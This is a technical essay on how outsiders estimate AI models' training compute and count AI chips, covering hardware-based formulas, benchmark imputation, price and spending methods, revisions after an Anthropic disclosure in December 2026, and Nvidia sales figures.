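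Estimates of GPT-4's training compute start from second-hand reports that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the length of the run as 90 to 100 days. With 95 days, the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 33%, close to the figures for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, the result is

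25,000 × 8.2 million seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

All the inputs are soft. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took under two months, so 60 days is possible, and OpenAI could have needed five months. Utilisation could have been as low as Beam's or as high as 50%. With 25,000 chips, those limits give:

| Length of run | 20% utilisation | 33% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
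| 60 days | 8.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 95 days | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 150 days | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |

The corners of the table are unlikely because they require both duration and utilisation to be at their limits. If those limits are each 90% intervals and the errors are independent, the combined 90% interval is a factor of about 1.9 either way, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 4.0 × 10^25. This assumes the chip count is right. Rumoured counts go as low as 10,000, which would divide every figure in the table by 2.5.

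This uncertainty carries over to other calculations. Lee estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. That number would be about 12 if GPT-4 took 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP and about 44 if it took 1.1 × 10^25.

For a later OpenAI run, Epoch AI published ranges for the inputs, which is better practice than giving a single number. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Epoch AI was estimating the run's cost, but the same inputs can be used to estimate its compute. Multiplying the low values together gives 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation, and multiplying the high values gives 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation. Treating the errors as independent narrows the range to 1.4 × 10^26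 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Most records in Epoch AI's database have a confidence label instead of a range, although a range would be more informative. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the current definition of these labels, which uses 90% intervals, dates from June 2024.

| Label | 90% interval | How a record earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times | The developer reports the figure, or reports every input, or leaves out only something minor such as utilisation |
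| Likely | Within 10 times | A further input is ambiguous, as with MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | Within about 31 times | The estimate rests almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported inputs, as with GPT-4 |

A record can be labelled Confident even if its utilisation is a guess, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. Beam's 18% is within a factor of 3 of a 40% guess, though the smallest Neurograf model, at about an eighth, is just outside it.

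The labels are coarse. Llama 3.1 405B is labeled Confident, which allows anything from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, even though Meta published the number and the chip-hours support it. For GPT-4, the Speculative label allows 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach the top of that range, 25,000 A100s would have had to run at full peak speed for more than two and a half years, while the bottom implies they averaged 1% of peak for 95 days. Some of the extra width is justified because the reports could be wrong about the cluster, but anyone who accepts the reported cluster can estimate the compute much more precisely than the label does.

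A record also has only one label for training compute, parameters and dataset size, which Epoch AI sets by the most uncertain of the three. A model with exactly known compute could therefore be labelled Likely because its dataset size is unknown. Anyone relying on a particular figure should read the notes in its record. They should also be wary of the question marks that, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, identify Speculative models in some of its charts.

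An estimate calculated from parameters and dataset size can still be imprecise, because it depends on the accuracy of both numbers. In its separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI grades its figure of 1.1 × 10^25 for Aramco's Metabrain AI as low-precision, even though it was calculated this way.

Published totals also have a margin of error. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring system for AI companies. The criteria require compute to one significant figure, so a developer could report "1 × 10^25" for anything from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25. They also require the type and number of chips, with no credit for the type alone. The hardware formula also needs both to produce an estimate.

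### Mistakes that recur

A handful of errors turn up repeatedly, and their sizes are predictable:

| Mistake | Example | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters for active parameters | DeepSeek-V3 | 18 times |
| Peak speed for achieved speed | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.9 times |
| FP8 peak with a utilisation measured against BF16 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2 times |
| "Sparse" peak for "dense" peak | Nvidia's GB200 systems | 2 times |
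| A model family's chip-hours for one model's | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 times |

Chips reach their "sparse" peak speed only when they can skip many of the multiplications, which ordinary training doesn't allow. For a GB200 system with 72 chips, Nvidia lists a sparse peak of 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. The peak that applies to training is half that, or 2.5 × 10^15 per chip.

News reports are a common source of the last mistake. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reported 39.3 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, but that number is Meta's total for three models. It also reported 16.55 trillion training tokens, a number Meta had derived from its scaling laws before the run, and 54 days of pretraining, the period over which Meta counted interruptions. The reported chip-hours and days are inconsistent. On the 16,384 chips that the article mentions, 54 days is 21 million chip-hours,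 and 39.3 million would take 100 days.

Implied utilisation is the best general check, but it catches only large errors. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tools for measuring AI systems, includes a utilisation calculator that uses the total parameter count when the active count is missing. For DeepSeek-V3, this would give a utilisation of several hundred percent, an obvious error. But for a model with half its parameters active, a true 20% would appear as a plausible 40%. Confusing FP8 with BF16 is equally hard to spot from outside, because real runs have achieved both 17% and 35%.

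## Estimating a model's compute when the developer publishes nothing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their leading models or the chip-hours used to train them, so an outsider can't use either formula. Outsiders can see a model's test scores, its price, and roughly how many chips and how much money the developer had, all of which tend to rise with training compute. But converting any of these into a FLOP count for a particular model requires further assumptions, and one bad assumption can make the estimate wrong by a factor of four or more.

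### Benchmark scores

Benchmark imputation estimates a closed model's training compute from its test scores, using other models whose training compute and scores on the same tests are public. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute and reads off the compute at the closed model's score. It then takes the median of these estimates.

The curve for one test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

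where x is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, x₀ is the point where the score reaches 50%, and k is the steepness. Solving for x gives x = x₀ + ln(score / (1 − score)) / k. Suppose that on some test ten times the compute lifts a score from 50% to 75%, which makes k about 1.1. Near the middle of that curve, a score of 52% instead of 50% raises the compute estimate by 18%. Near the top, 97% instead of 95% triples it. A test that the best models have nearly solved therefore says very little about their compute, and a median over many tests only helps if most of them are still hard.

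Epoch AI checked the method by hiding models with known compute and imputing them from the rest.

| Hidden model | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (whole family hidden) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
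| Llama 3 70B (whole family hidden) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B (whole family hidden) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates are too high. The estimate for Llama 3 405B changes from 2.6 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 depending only on whether the reference set includes smaller models from the same family, so the choice of reference models matters about as much as the closed model's own performance.

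The method's main weakness is that it assumes the closed model's developer was as efficient as the reference developers. The curve gives the compute they would have needed to reach a score, so if the closed model's developer needed a third as much, the estimate is three times too high. DeepSeek-V2 is the clearest case in the table, since it scored about as well as a reference model trained with 4.6 times as much compute. Efficiency also improves over time, and if it doubles every nine months, using reference models a year older than the closed model makes the estimate about 2.5 times too high.

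Epoch AI tries to correct for this by keeping only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because it thinks closed models of 2024 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably more efficient than that. This lowers every estimate, and the estimate for a closed model that was trained inefficiently will be too low. The test above can't show which error is more common among the leading companies, because all the models hidden in it come from developers who publish.

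Imputation also works for fewer and fewer new models. Epoch AI declined to use it on reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others in the analysis, because the method would probably have overstated its compute. Nearly every leading model of 2026 is a reasoning model and came out later still.

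Epoch AI warns researchers to remove imputed compute figures before studying how benchmark scores depend on compute. Those figures are derived from an assumed relationship between the two, so including them would make the analysis circular. Epoch's database has a field for the estimation method, which makes them easy to filter out.

### Prices

A developer that sells access to a model publishes a price per million tokens, and the price has some relation to what the model costs to run. Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on LessWrong, has applied this reasoning to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, and he restates several of his assumptions in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov mostly worked forwards, from a guess at training compute to a model size to a profit margin, and then compared the margin with what analysts had reported. Someone who starts from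 the price has to run the same steps backwards:

1. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.8. If 89% of that is margin, processing a million tokens costs it $0.55.
2. At $1.23 an hour for one of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, $0.55 buys 0.45 chip-hours.
3. The chip does 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP8. At 60% utilisation, 0.45 hours is 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP.
4. Reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a million tokens at that cost implies 630 billion active parameters.
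5. At 120 training tokens per active parameter, the developer used 76 trillion tokens.
6. Six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 6.3 × 10^11 × 7.6 × 10^13 ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

The steps use the input price because arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip processes a prompt. When the model generates its answer, memory speed is usually the limit, and the cost then depends on the length of the conversation, which outsiders don't know.

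Steps 4 to 6 use the number of parameters twice, once for the size of the model and once for the amount of text. Training compute therefore rises with the square of the parameter count, and any error in the first four steps doubles on a log scale. The margin is the largest source of error. With a margin of 80% instead of 89%, serving costs $1.00, the model has about 1.1 trillion active parameters, and training compute is 9.5 × 10^26. With 94%, training compute is 8.5 × 10^25. Both margins are believable, yet the two estimates differ by a factor of eleven.

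Reported margins constrain this a little. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's overall margin on Opus 4.8 above 80%, and Nesov's assumptions gave 83% to 84% overall, or 89% on input tokens alone. But "above 80%" is only a lower limit on the margin, so it puts an upper limit on the model's size and not a lower one.

Prices can also change when the model's size has not. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Opus 4.5 cost $5. At a constant margin and on the same chips, the steps above would imply a ninefold drop in training compute, and some readers concluded that Opus 4.5 was a much smaller model. Nesov's explanation is that Anthropic designed the Opus 4 line for large Trainium 2 systems that Amazon was still building in 2025, so the early versions ran on less suitable hardware and cost more to serve. Readers can't tell from prices alone which explanation is right.

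Step 5 has been a source of error for longer than any other step. Until 2023 it was fairly safe, because developers chose a model size to get the lowest loss for their training budget. Then ChatGPT made serving models to users the main expense for many developers. Epoch AI explains that this made it cheaper overall to train a smaller model on more text than the scaling laws recommend, a practice called overtraining. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both had 70-billion-parameter versions, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion, so the second took 7.5 times the compute.

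Open models now vary widely in training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 20 and Llama 3.1 405B had 39, while DeepSeek-V3 had 400 per active parameter and Qwen3-8B had roughly 4,500. Nesov's figure of 120 triples the Llama 3.1 405B ratio to adjust for mixture-of-experts designs with eight times as many total parameters as active ones. Applied to DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, it gives 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the true figure. Reinforcement learning widens the gap further, because it adds compute without adding parameters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, raises the possibility that reinforcement learning leaves models 100 times over-trained by the Chinchilla standard.

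Inferring compute from price is most useful for a developer's largest model at its first release, because that model is the most likely to have a compute-optimal size. In other cases, the method gives a serving cost and perhaps a parameter count, and the last two steps are close to guesswork.

### Capacity and spending

The remaining approach is to estimate what the developer could have run. A capacity estimate multiplies the number of chips the developer had by the share it could spare for one run, the speed of each chip, utilisation and the length of the run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI researcher Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. Giving half the company's chips to a single run for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", in You's words, because OpenAI also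 needs chips to serve users and run experiments.

The same article mentions an estimate that serving users takes 44% of the total. That leaves 280,000 chips. If they are all H100s running at 40% of their BF16 peak for 90 days, then:

| Share of the remaining chips in one run | Chips | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 56,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Half | 140,000 | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| All | 280,000 | 8.6 × 10^26 |

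The share is the least certain input, and only the developer knows it. The last row is an upper bound that no company would choose to reach, but it can still be useful. It was enough for You to doubt that OpenAI had trained anything at a hundred times GPT-4's scale.

Sometimes a developer gives a clue about the size of its training cluster. In December 2024 Anthropic wrote that a planned Amazon cluster would have five times the computing power used to train its current generation of leading models. Nesov assumed the planned cluster would have 400,000 Trainium 2 chips, equal to about 250,000 H100s, which puts the training cluster at 50,000 H100s. Running for three months in FP8 at 40% utilisation, those would do 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This estimate depends on two guesses. The first is the size of the planned cluster, since 200,000 chips would give 25,000 H100s and half the compute. The second is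 what Anthropic meant by its current generation, since the only Opus on sale at the time was Claude 3 Opus.

Compute can be estimated from spending in the same way as from chips. An H100 that rents for $2 to $3 an hour and averages 40% of its BF16 peak does about 5 to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. Dividing Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by that cost gives about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. So each dollar of final-run spending probably bought between 5 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP on chips of that generation.

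When a developer states the training cost of a single model, estimating compute from that cost is a decent method. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from its known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had disclosed only a vague cost, "a few tens of millions of dollars", so Epoch AI's estimate covers a ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

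Company-wide spending is much less informative, because most of it never goes into a final training run. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about 12% of its research compute budget on final runs, excluding its Hailuo video models (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), and that this is close to OpenAI's ratio. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. At MiniMax's ratio, $0.6 billion to $2.1 billion of that would have gone to final runs, enough for between 3 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP across all the models OpenAI trained that year. Estimating the compute for any one of those models requires a further assumption about how the total was divided. For Hailuo 02, Epoch AI's 90% interval for spending ran from $5 million to $51 million. It checked the middle of that interval against the Hailuo models' share of revenue, on the theory that companies spend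 more on training their more important products.

The spending bound gets looser as companies grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at close to $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At the same prices per FLOP, $10 billion buys 5 × 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, so a 10^26 FLOP training run would take only 1% to 2% of that quarter's spending. Assuming that Anthropic put even a tenth of its quarterly compute into a single model would give an estimate of 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, five to ten times the size of that run.

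### How far the estimates disagree

For the best-known closed models, published figures differ by anything from a factor of two to nearly ten.

| Model | Lower figure (FLOP) | Higher figure (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, Epoch AI, from benchmarks | 6 × 10^26, Nesov, from capacity | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25, Epoch AI, cited in a 2026 paper | 4.5 × 10^26, a LessWrong scenario, from size and tokens | 7 |
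| Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10^26, from its reported cost | 5 × 10^26, Epoch AI | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26, Epoch AI, by comparison with other models | 3 × 10^26, Nesov, from capacity | 2 |

The number format alone could account for a factor of two in the gap between the GPT-4.5 estimates. Nesov assumed that a cluster of 100,000 H100s trained the model in FP8, and in BF16 the same cluster would have done 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Imputation from benchmarks probably accounts for the rest, because Epoch AI later moved towards the higher figure. Its article on GPT-5 put GPT-4.5's pretraining at around $200 million, which buys 1 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about two to three times what the benchmarks had suggested. If that is right, GPT-4.5 scored like a model trained with far less compute, so imputation gave too low a figure. This is the opposite of its usual error and one reason not to treat imputed figures as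 upper bounds.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, as a target for a simulated training run, but gives no range or confidence label. The estimate would range from 2.2 × 10^25 to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP if it were labelled Confident, and from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range, if it were labelled Speculative.

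The figure also isn't directly comparable with the 6.4 × 10^25 that Epoch AI listed for GPT-4.5 in mid-2025, because Epoch AI made the two estimates at different times. Together they imply that OpenAI's compute rose slightly from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, but in September 2025 Epoch AI argued that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more.

No GPT-5 hardware details are public, so Epoch AI argues from OpenAI's training methods that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. New reasoning methods had made reinforcement learning so effective that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training match a $200 million pretraining run. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, with competitors catching up, lacked the time, experiments and training data to apply the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5.

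The higher GPT-5 figure is based on a scenario in which the model is small but heavily overtrained. With 250 billion active parameters and 300 trillion tokens, pretraining would take 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. With the compute-optimal 30 trillion tokens, it would take 4.5 × 10^25, a little under Epoch AI's total. The person who proposed the scenario thought 300 trillion tokens unlikely, but it shows that someone could know GPT-5's exact size and still misestimate its compute by a factor of ten.

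The agreement on Grok 4 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the cost and compute estimates both come from Epoch AI and probably share inputs. xAI's compute is also easier to estimate than its rivals'. For its earlier Grok models, Epoch AI had training times, hardware details, and public statements from the company and Elon Musk, and it rates its figure of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3 as high-precision.

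There are few estimates to compare for Google's recent models. Epoch AI estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra by combining imputation with known hardware details, and imputed 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It gives no number for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, but infers that both are above 10^25 FLOP because they perform at least as well as 1.5 Pro and Google has plenty of chips. The lower bound for both therefore depends on the imputed figure for 1.5 Pro. A guess on LessWrong puts Gemini 3 Pro at 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, which would be 1.7 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

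### Small tests against what developers have said

Developers occasionally disclose information that can be used to check an earlier estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI had imputed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the model from benchmarks. It interpreted a nearly identical remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet as implying between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the imputed figure is close to the middle of that range on a log scale. The imputation passed this check, but it would also have passed if it had been wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction.

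The startup Inflection AI announced that its model Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24, which is less than the 1.0 × 10^25 Inflection had already reported for its earlier and weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI resolved the conflict by recording 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2.5 as well. It could instead have raised its GPT-4 estimate to at least 2.5 × 10^25, about 20% higher and well within the uncertainty. But Inflection presumably had no inside knowledge of GPT-4, so its 40% may itself rest on an outside estimate.

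### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

A much more serious test came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, he said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less. backslashN notes that he added in a follow-up that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

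Nesov had estimated that the initial pretraining of Opus 4.x alone took about 3 × 10^26 FP8 operations. If the Opus models released in 2026 are among the "most", this estimate was at least three times too high. If later training also added a fifth to the pretraining compute, the implied total was at least 3.6 times too high.

Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 is harder to check, because the model came out in 2025 and McCandlish's statement doesn't cover it. Nesov had guessed that the later Opus 4 versions all came from the same pretraining run. If so, that run used less than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 was also too high, although its stated range, which started at 5 × 10^25, allowed for this. The change of tokenizer between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is evidence against a shared run. Nesov doesn't find it decisive, because a developer can adapt an existing model to a new tokenizer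 by retraining a few layers.

These two estimates for Opus 4 were quite possibly both too high, even though they came from different methods and were within a factor of two of each other. Before the disclosure, that agreement looked reassuring.

### Which assumptions Nesov changed

Nesov replied the next day and went through the assumptions one at a time. In the original estimate, 50,000 H100s training in FP8 gave 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A model with 650 billion active parameters, trained on 120 tokens per parameter, gave 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had picked the model size to suit the compute, so the match did not confirm the estimate. The only outside check was the profit margin, which had come out about right.

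Nesov's revision cuts the total by a factor of about four:

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation when serving the model | 0.6 to 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Pretraining compute | 3 × 10^26 | 7 to 8 × 10^25 |

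Halving both the number of chips and their speed brings the hardware-based estimate to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate from the model's size and training data is 6 × 4.5 × 10^11 parameters × 2.7 × 10^13 tokens, or 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov had assumed FP8 because Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, while older chips are only twice as fast. Nesov took the larger speedup as a sign that the leading developers were already training in FP8.

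Serving utilisation has no direct effect on training compute, but it had to change to keep the margin at a level Nesov thought the reports supported. The cost of serving a token is proportional to active parameters divided by utilisation, so a smaller model at the old utilisation would have been cheaper to run and had a higher margin. Cutting the model from 650 to 450 billion parameters and utilisation from 0.6 to about 0.4 keeps that cost about the same.

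This is a sensible repair, and it is far from the only one. McCandlish's statement puts a single upper limit on a product of several unknowns. Each of the following also satisfies it and leaves the margin alone:

| Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Serving utilisation | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 billion | 30 | 0.6 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| 450 billion | 60 | 0.4 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
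| 325 billion | 120 | 0.3 | 7.6 × 10^25 |

The training format is just as uncertain, since 12,500 H100s in FP8 do the same number of operations in a given time as 25,000 in BF16. The disclosure showed that the total was too high but not which assumption was wrong, so Nesov reasonably spread the correction over several. The new figure of 450 billion parameters is therefore hardly better supported than the old 650 billion.

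Kaplan released a second clue the same day, Anthropic's pretraining loss for its models since 2023. Nesov thinks the shape of that curve, and of OpenAI's, suggests that both companies keep pretraining the same model between releases. If so, only some versions of a model have a compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, because the early ones have been trained on too little text for their size and the later ones on too much. Nesov thinks Opus 5.0 may have used less compute than the older Opus 4.8, which no method based on price or release order would have predicted.

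Compute estimates inferred from a loss curve with the old scaling laws are very sensitive to errors in the loss. If loss is proportional to C^-0.05, where C is compute, then compute is proportional to loss to the power of minus 20. A 1% error in the loss therefore shifts the compute estimate by 22%, and a 5% error shifts it by a factor of 2.7. The relation also holds only for a fixed training method, while McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

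### What the disclosure leaves open

McCandlish gave no total for any model. His "less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 1 × 10^25, and he said that some models were considerably lower.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and the exceptions are likely to be the models people care about. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had included in its charts but not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

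McCandlish says the totals include reinforcement learning, which settles the biggest question about reasoning models, but not whether they include synthetic data or how Anthropic treats a model that continues from an earlier one. Distillation could matter more than either, because the usual counting rules leave out the teacher model's training compute. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may be the result of continued pretraining combined with distillation from the base model of Mythos 5. Such a model could be counted as under 10^26 even if the total including its teacher's training were far higher.

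The disclosure is also weak evidence about other companies' compute. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledged that it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, outside estimates for GPT-5 or Gemini may have been about right even though those for Claude were too high. Otherwise, estimates for other companies' models may also need to be lowered. backslashN already sees the statement as bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

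Nesov applied the same factor of four to the models that McCandlish's statement doesn't cover. Nesov had put Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FP8 operations, and in the reply uses 3 × 10^26 in BF16 as a working figure for Fable 5.0. Nesov's estimate for an Anthropic pretraining run delayed to January 2027 fell from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27. These changes are justified if the mistake was in something common to all the estimates, such as the number format or the chips Anthropic gives to a run. If the mistake was specific to Opus, because Anthropic made those models unusually small or trained them partly on a larger model's outputs, the old figures for Mythos and Fable could still be right.

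## Estimating how many AI chips exist and who has them

Nesov's estimate for Claude Opus 4 started from a guess that Anthropic trained on 50,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders can check such guesses against a count of the world's AI chips. That count is based on better evidence than most estimates of training compute, because nearly all the chips come from a few companies and the largest, Nvidia, has to report its revenue every quarter.

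### How to count chips

The usual method starts from sales:

1. Find the chip maker's revenue from AI chips in a given period.
2. Split it among chip models, using what the company has told investors.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price to get a number of chips.
4. Multiply by the model's speed relative to an H100.
5. Add up the periods, then leave out chips that buyers haven't installed yet and chips that have failed or retired.

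For chips that nobody sells, an estimator can start from factory production. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), and the yield, or share of dies that work, is 60%. The factory makes 360,000 good dies a month, and if each finished chip needs two, that is enough for 2.2 million chips a year. At a 40% yield, it would be enough for 1.4 million. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the dies, so output can't exceed what the scarcest input allows.

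For step 4, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

| Chip | Maker | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20, a slower chip for China | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| Blackwell (GB200), successor to the H100 | Nvidia | 2.5 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |
| Trainium 2 | Amazon | 0.66 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |

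These ratios are a better guide to training than to serving users, which depends heavily on memory. The H20 is the extreme case. It is arguably better than an H100 at serving models, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

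### One year of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reported $115.3 billion of data-centre revenue for fiscal year 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025), of which $102.3 billion was for computing and the rest for networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its sales estimates, treats 95% to 99% of the computing revenue as hardware. At 97%, hardware revenue would be $99.2 billion.

Blackwell brought in $11 billion, all near the end of the year. The H20 accounted for about 13% of sales, and nearly all the rest came from the H100 and the H200, which is an H100 with more memory. The prices below are the geometric means of Epoch AI's ranges.

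| Product | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 2.67 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 0.75 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.16 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.0 million | 3.6 million |

The H20 row agrees with analysts' estimate, reported by Reuters, of about a million shipped in 2024.

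The total depends most on the assumed chip prices. Epoch AI's 2024 price range for the H100 and H200 is $25,000 to $32,000, and varying that price alone moves the total from 3.9 million at the low end to 3.3 million at the high end. Setting all three prices to the low ends of their ranges gives 4.1 million, and setting them to the high ends gives 3.1 million. Prices are hard to estimate partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. One estimate puts the price of an eight-chip H100 server about 38% above that of the chips alone, but Epoch AI thinks most buyers get their servers from other companies.

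The product mix matters because compute per dollar varies widely between chips. At these prices, $1 million buys about 35 H100-equivalents as H100s, 68 as Blackwells and 12 as H20s. Moving $5 billion from the H100 row to the Blackwell row adds about 160,000 H100-equivalents to the total, or 5%. Treating the whole year's revenue as H100 sales would give 3.5 million, which is almost right because the overestimate for H20s roughly cancels the underestimate for Blackwells. A few months later, when Blackwell was nearly 70% of sales, the same shortcut would have given a total about a third too low.

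Chips also do not start running as soon as they are sold. Blackwell's $11 billion was about a third of the last quarter's sales, so that quarter's shipments came to roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If buyers take three months to install chips, more than a third of the year's shipments were not yet running when the year ended. The cloud company CoreWeave gave its installation time as about three months in May 2025 and had shortened it to weeks by the end of that year. But Nvidia may record a sale to a server maker well before the server reaches a data centre, which would lengthen the delay.

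Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips start operating one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if they take two quarters. This gap is wider than the one between the lowest and highest prices in the Nvidia example.

Retirements are a much smaller correction, which Epoch AI doesn't make. Nvidia's computing revenue for the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion. If all of it had come from A100s sold at about $12,000 each, those chips would add up to 0.3 million H100-equivalents, and scrapping them all would reduce the 2025 stock by only 1.5%. Retirements will matter more if sales growth slows.

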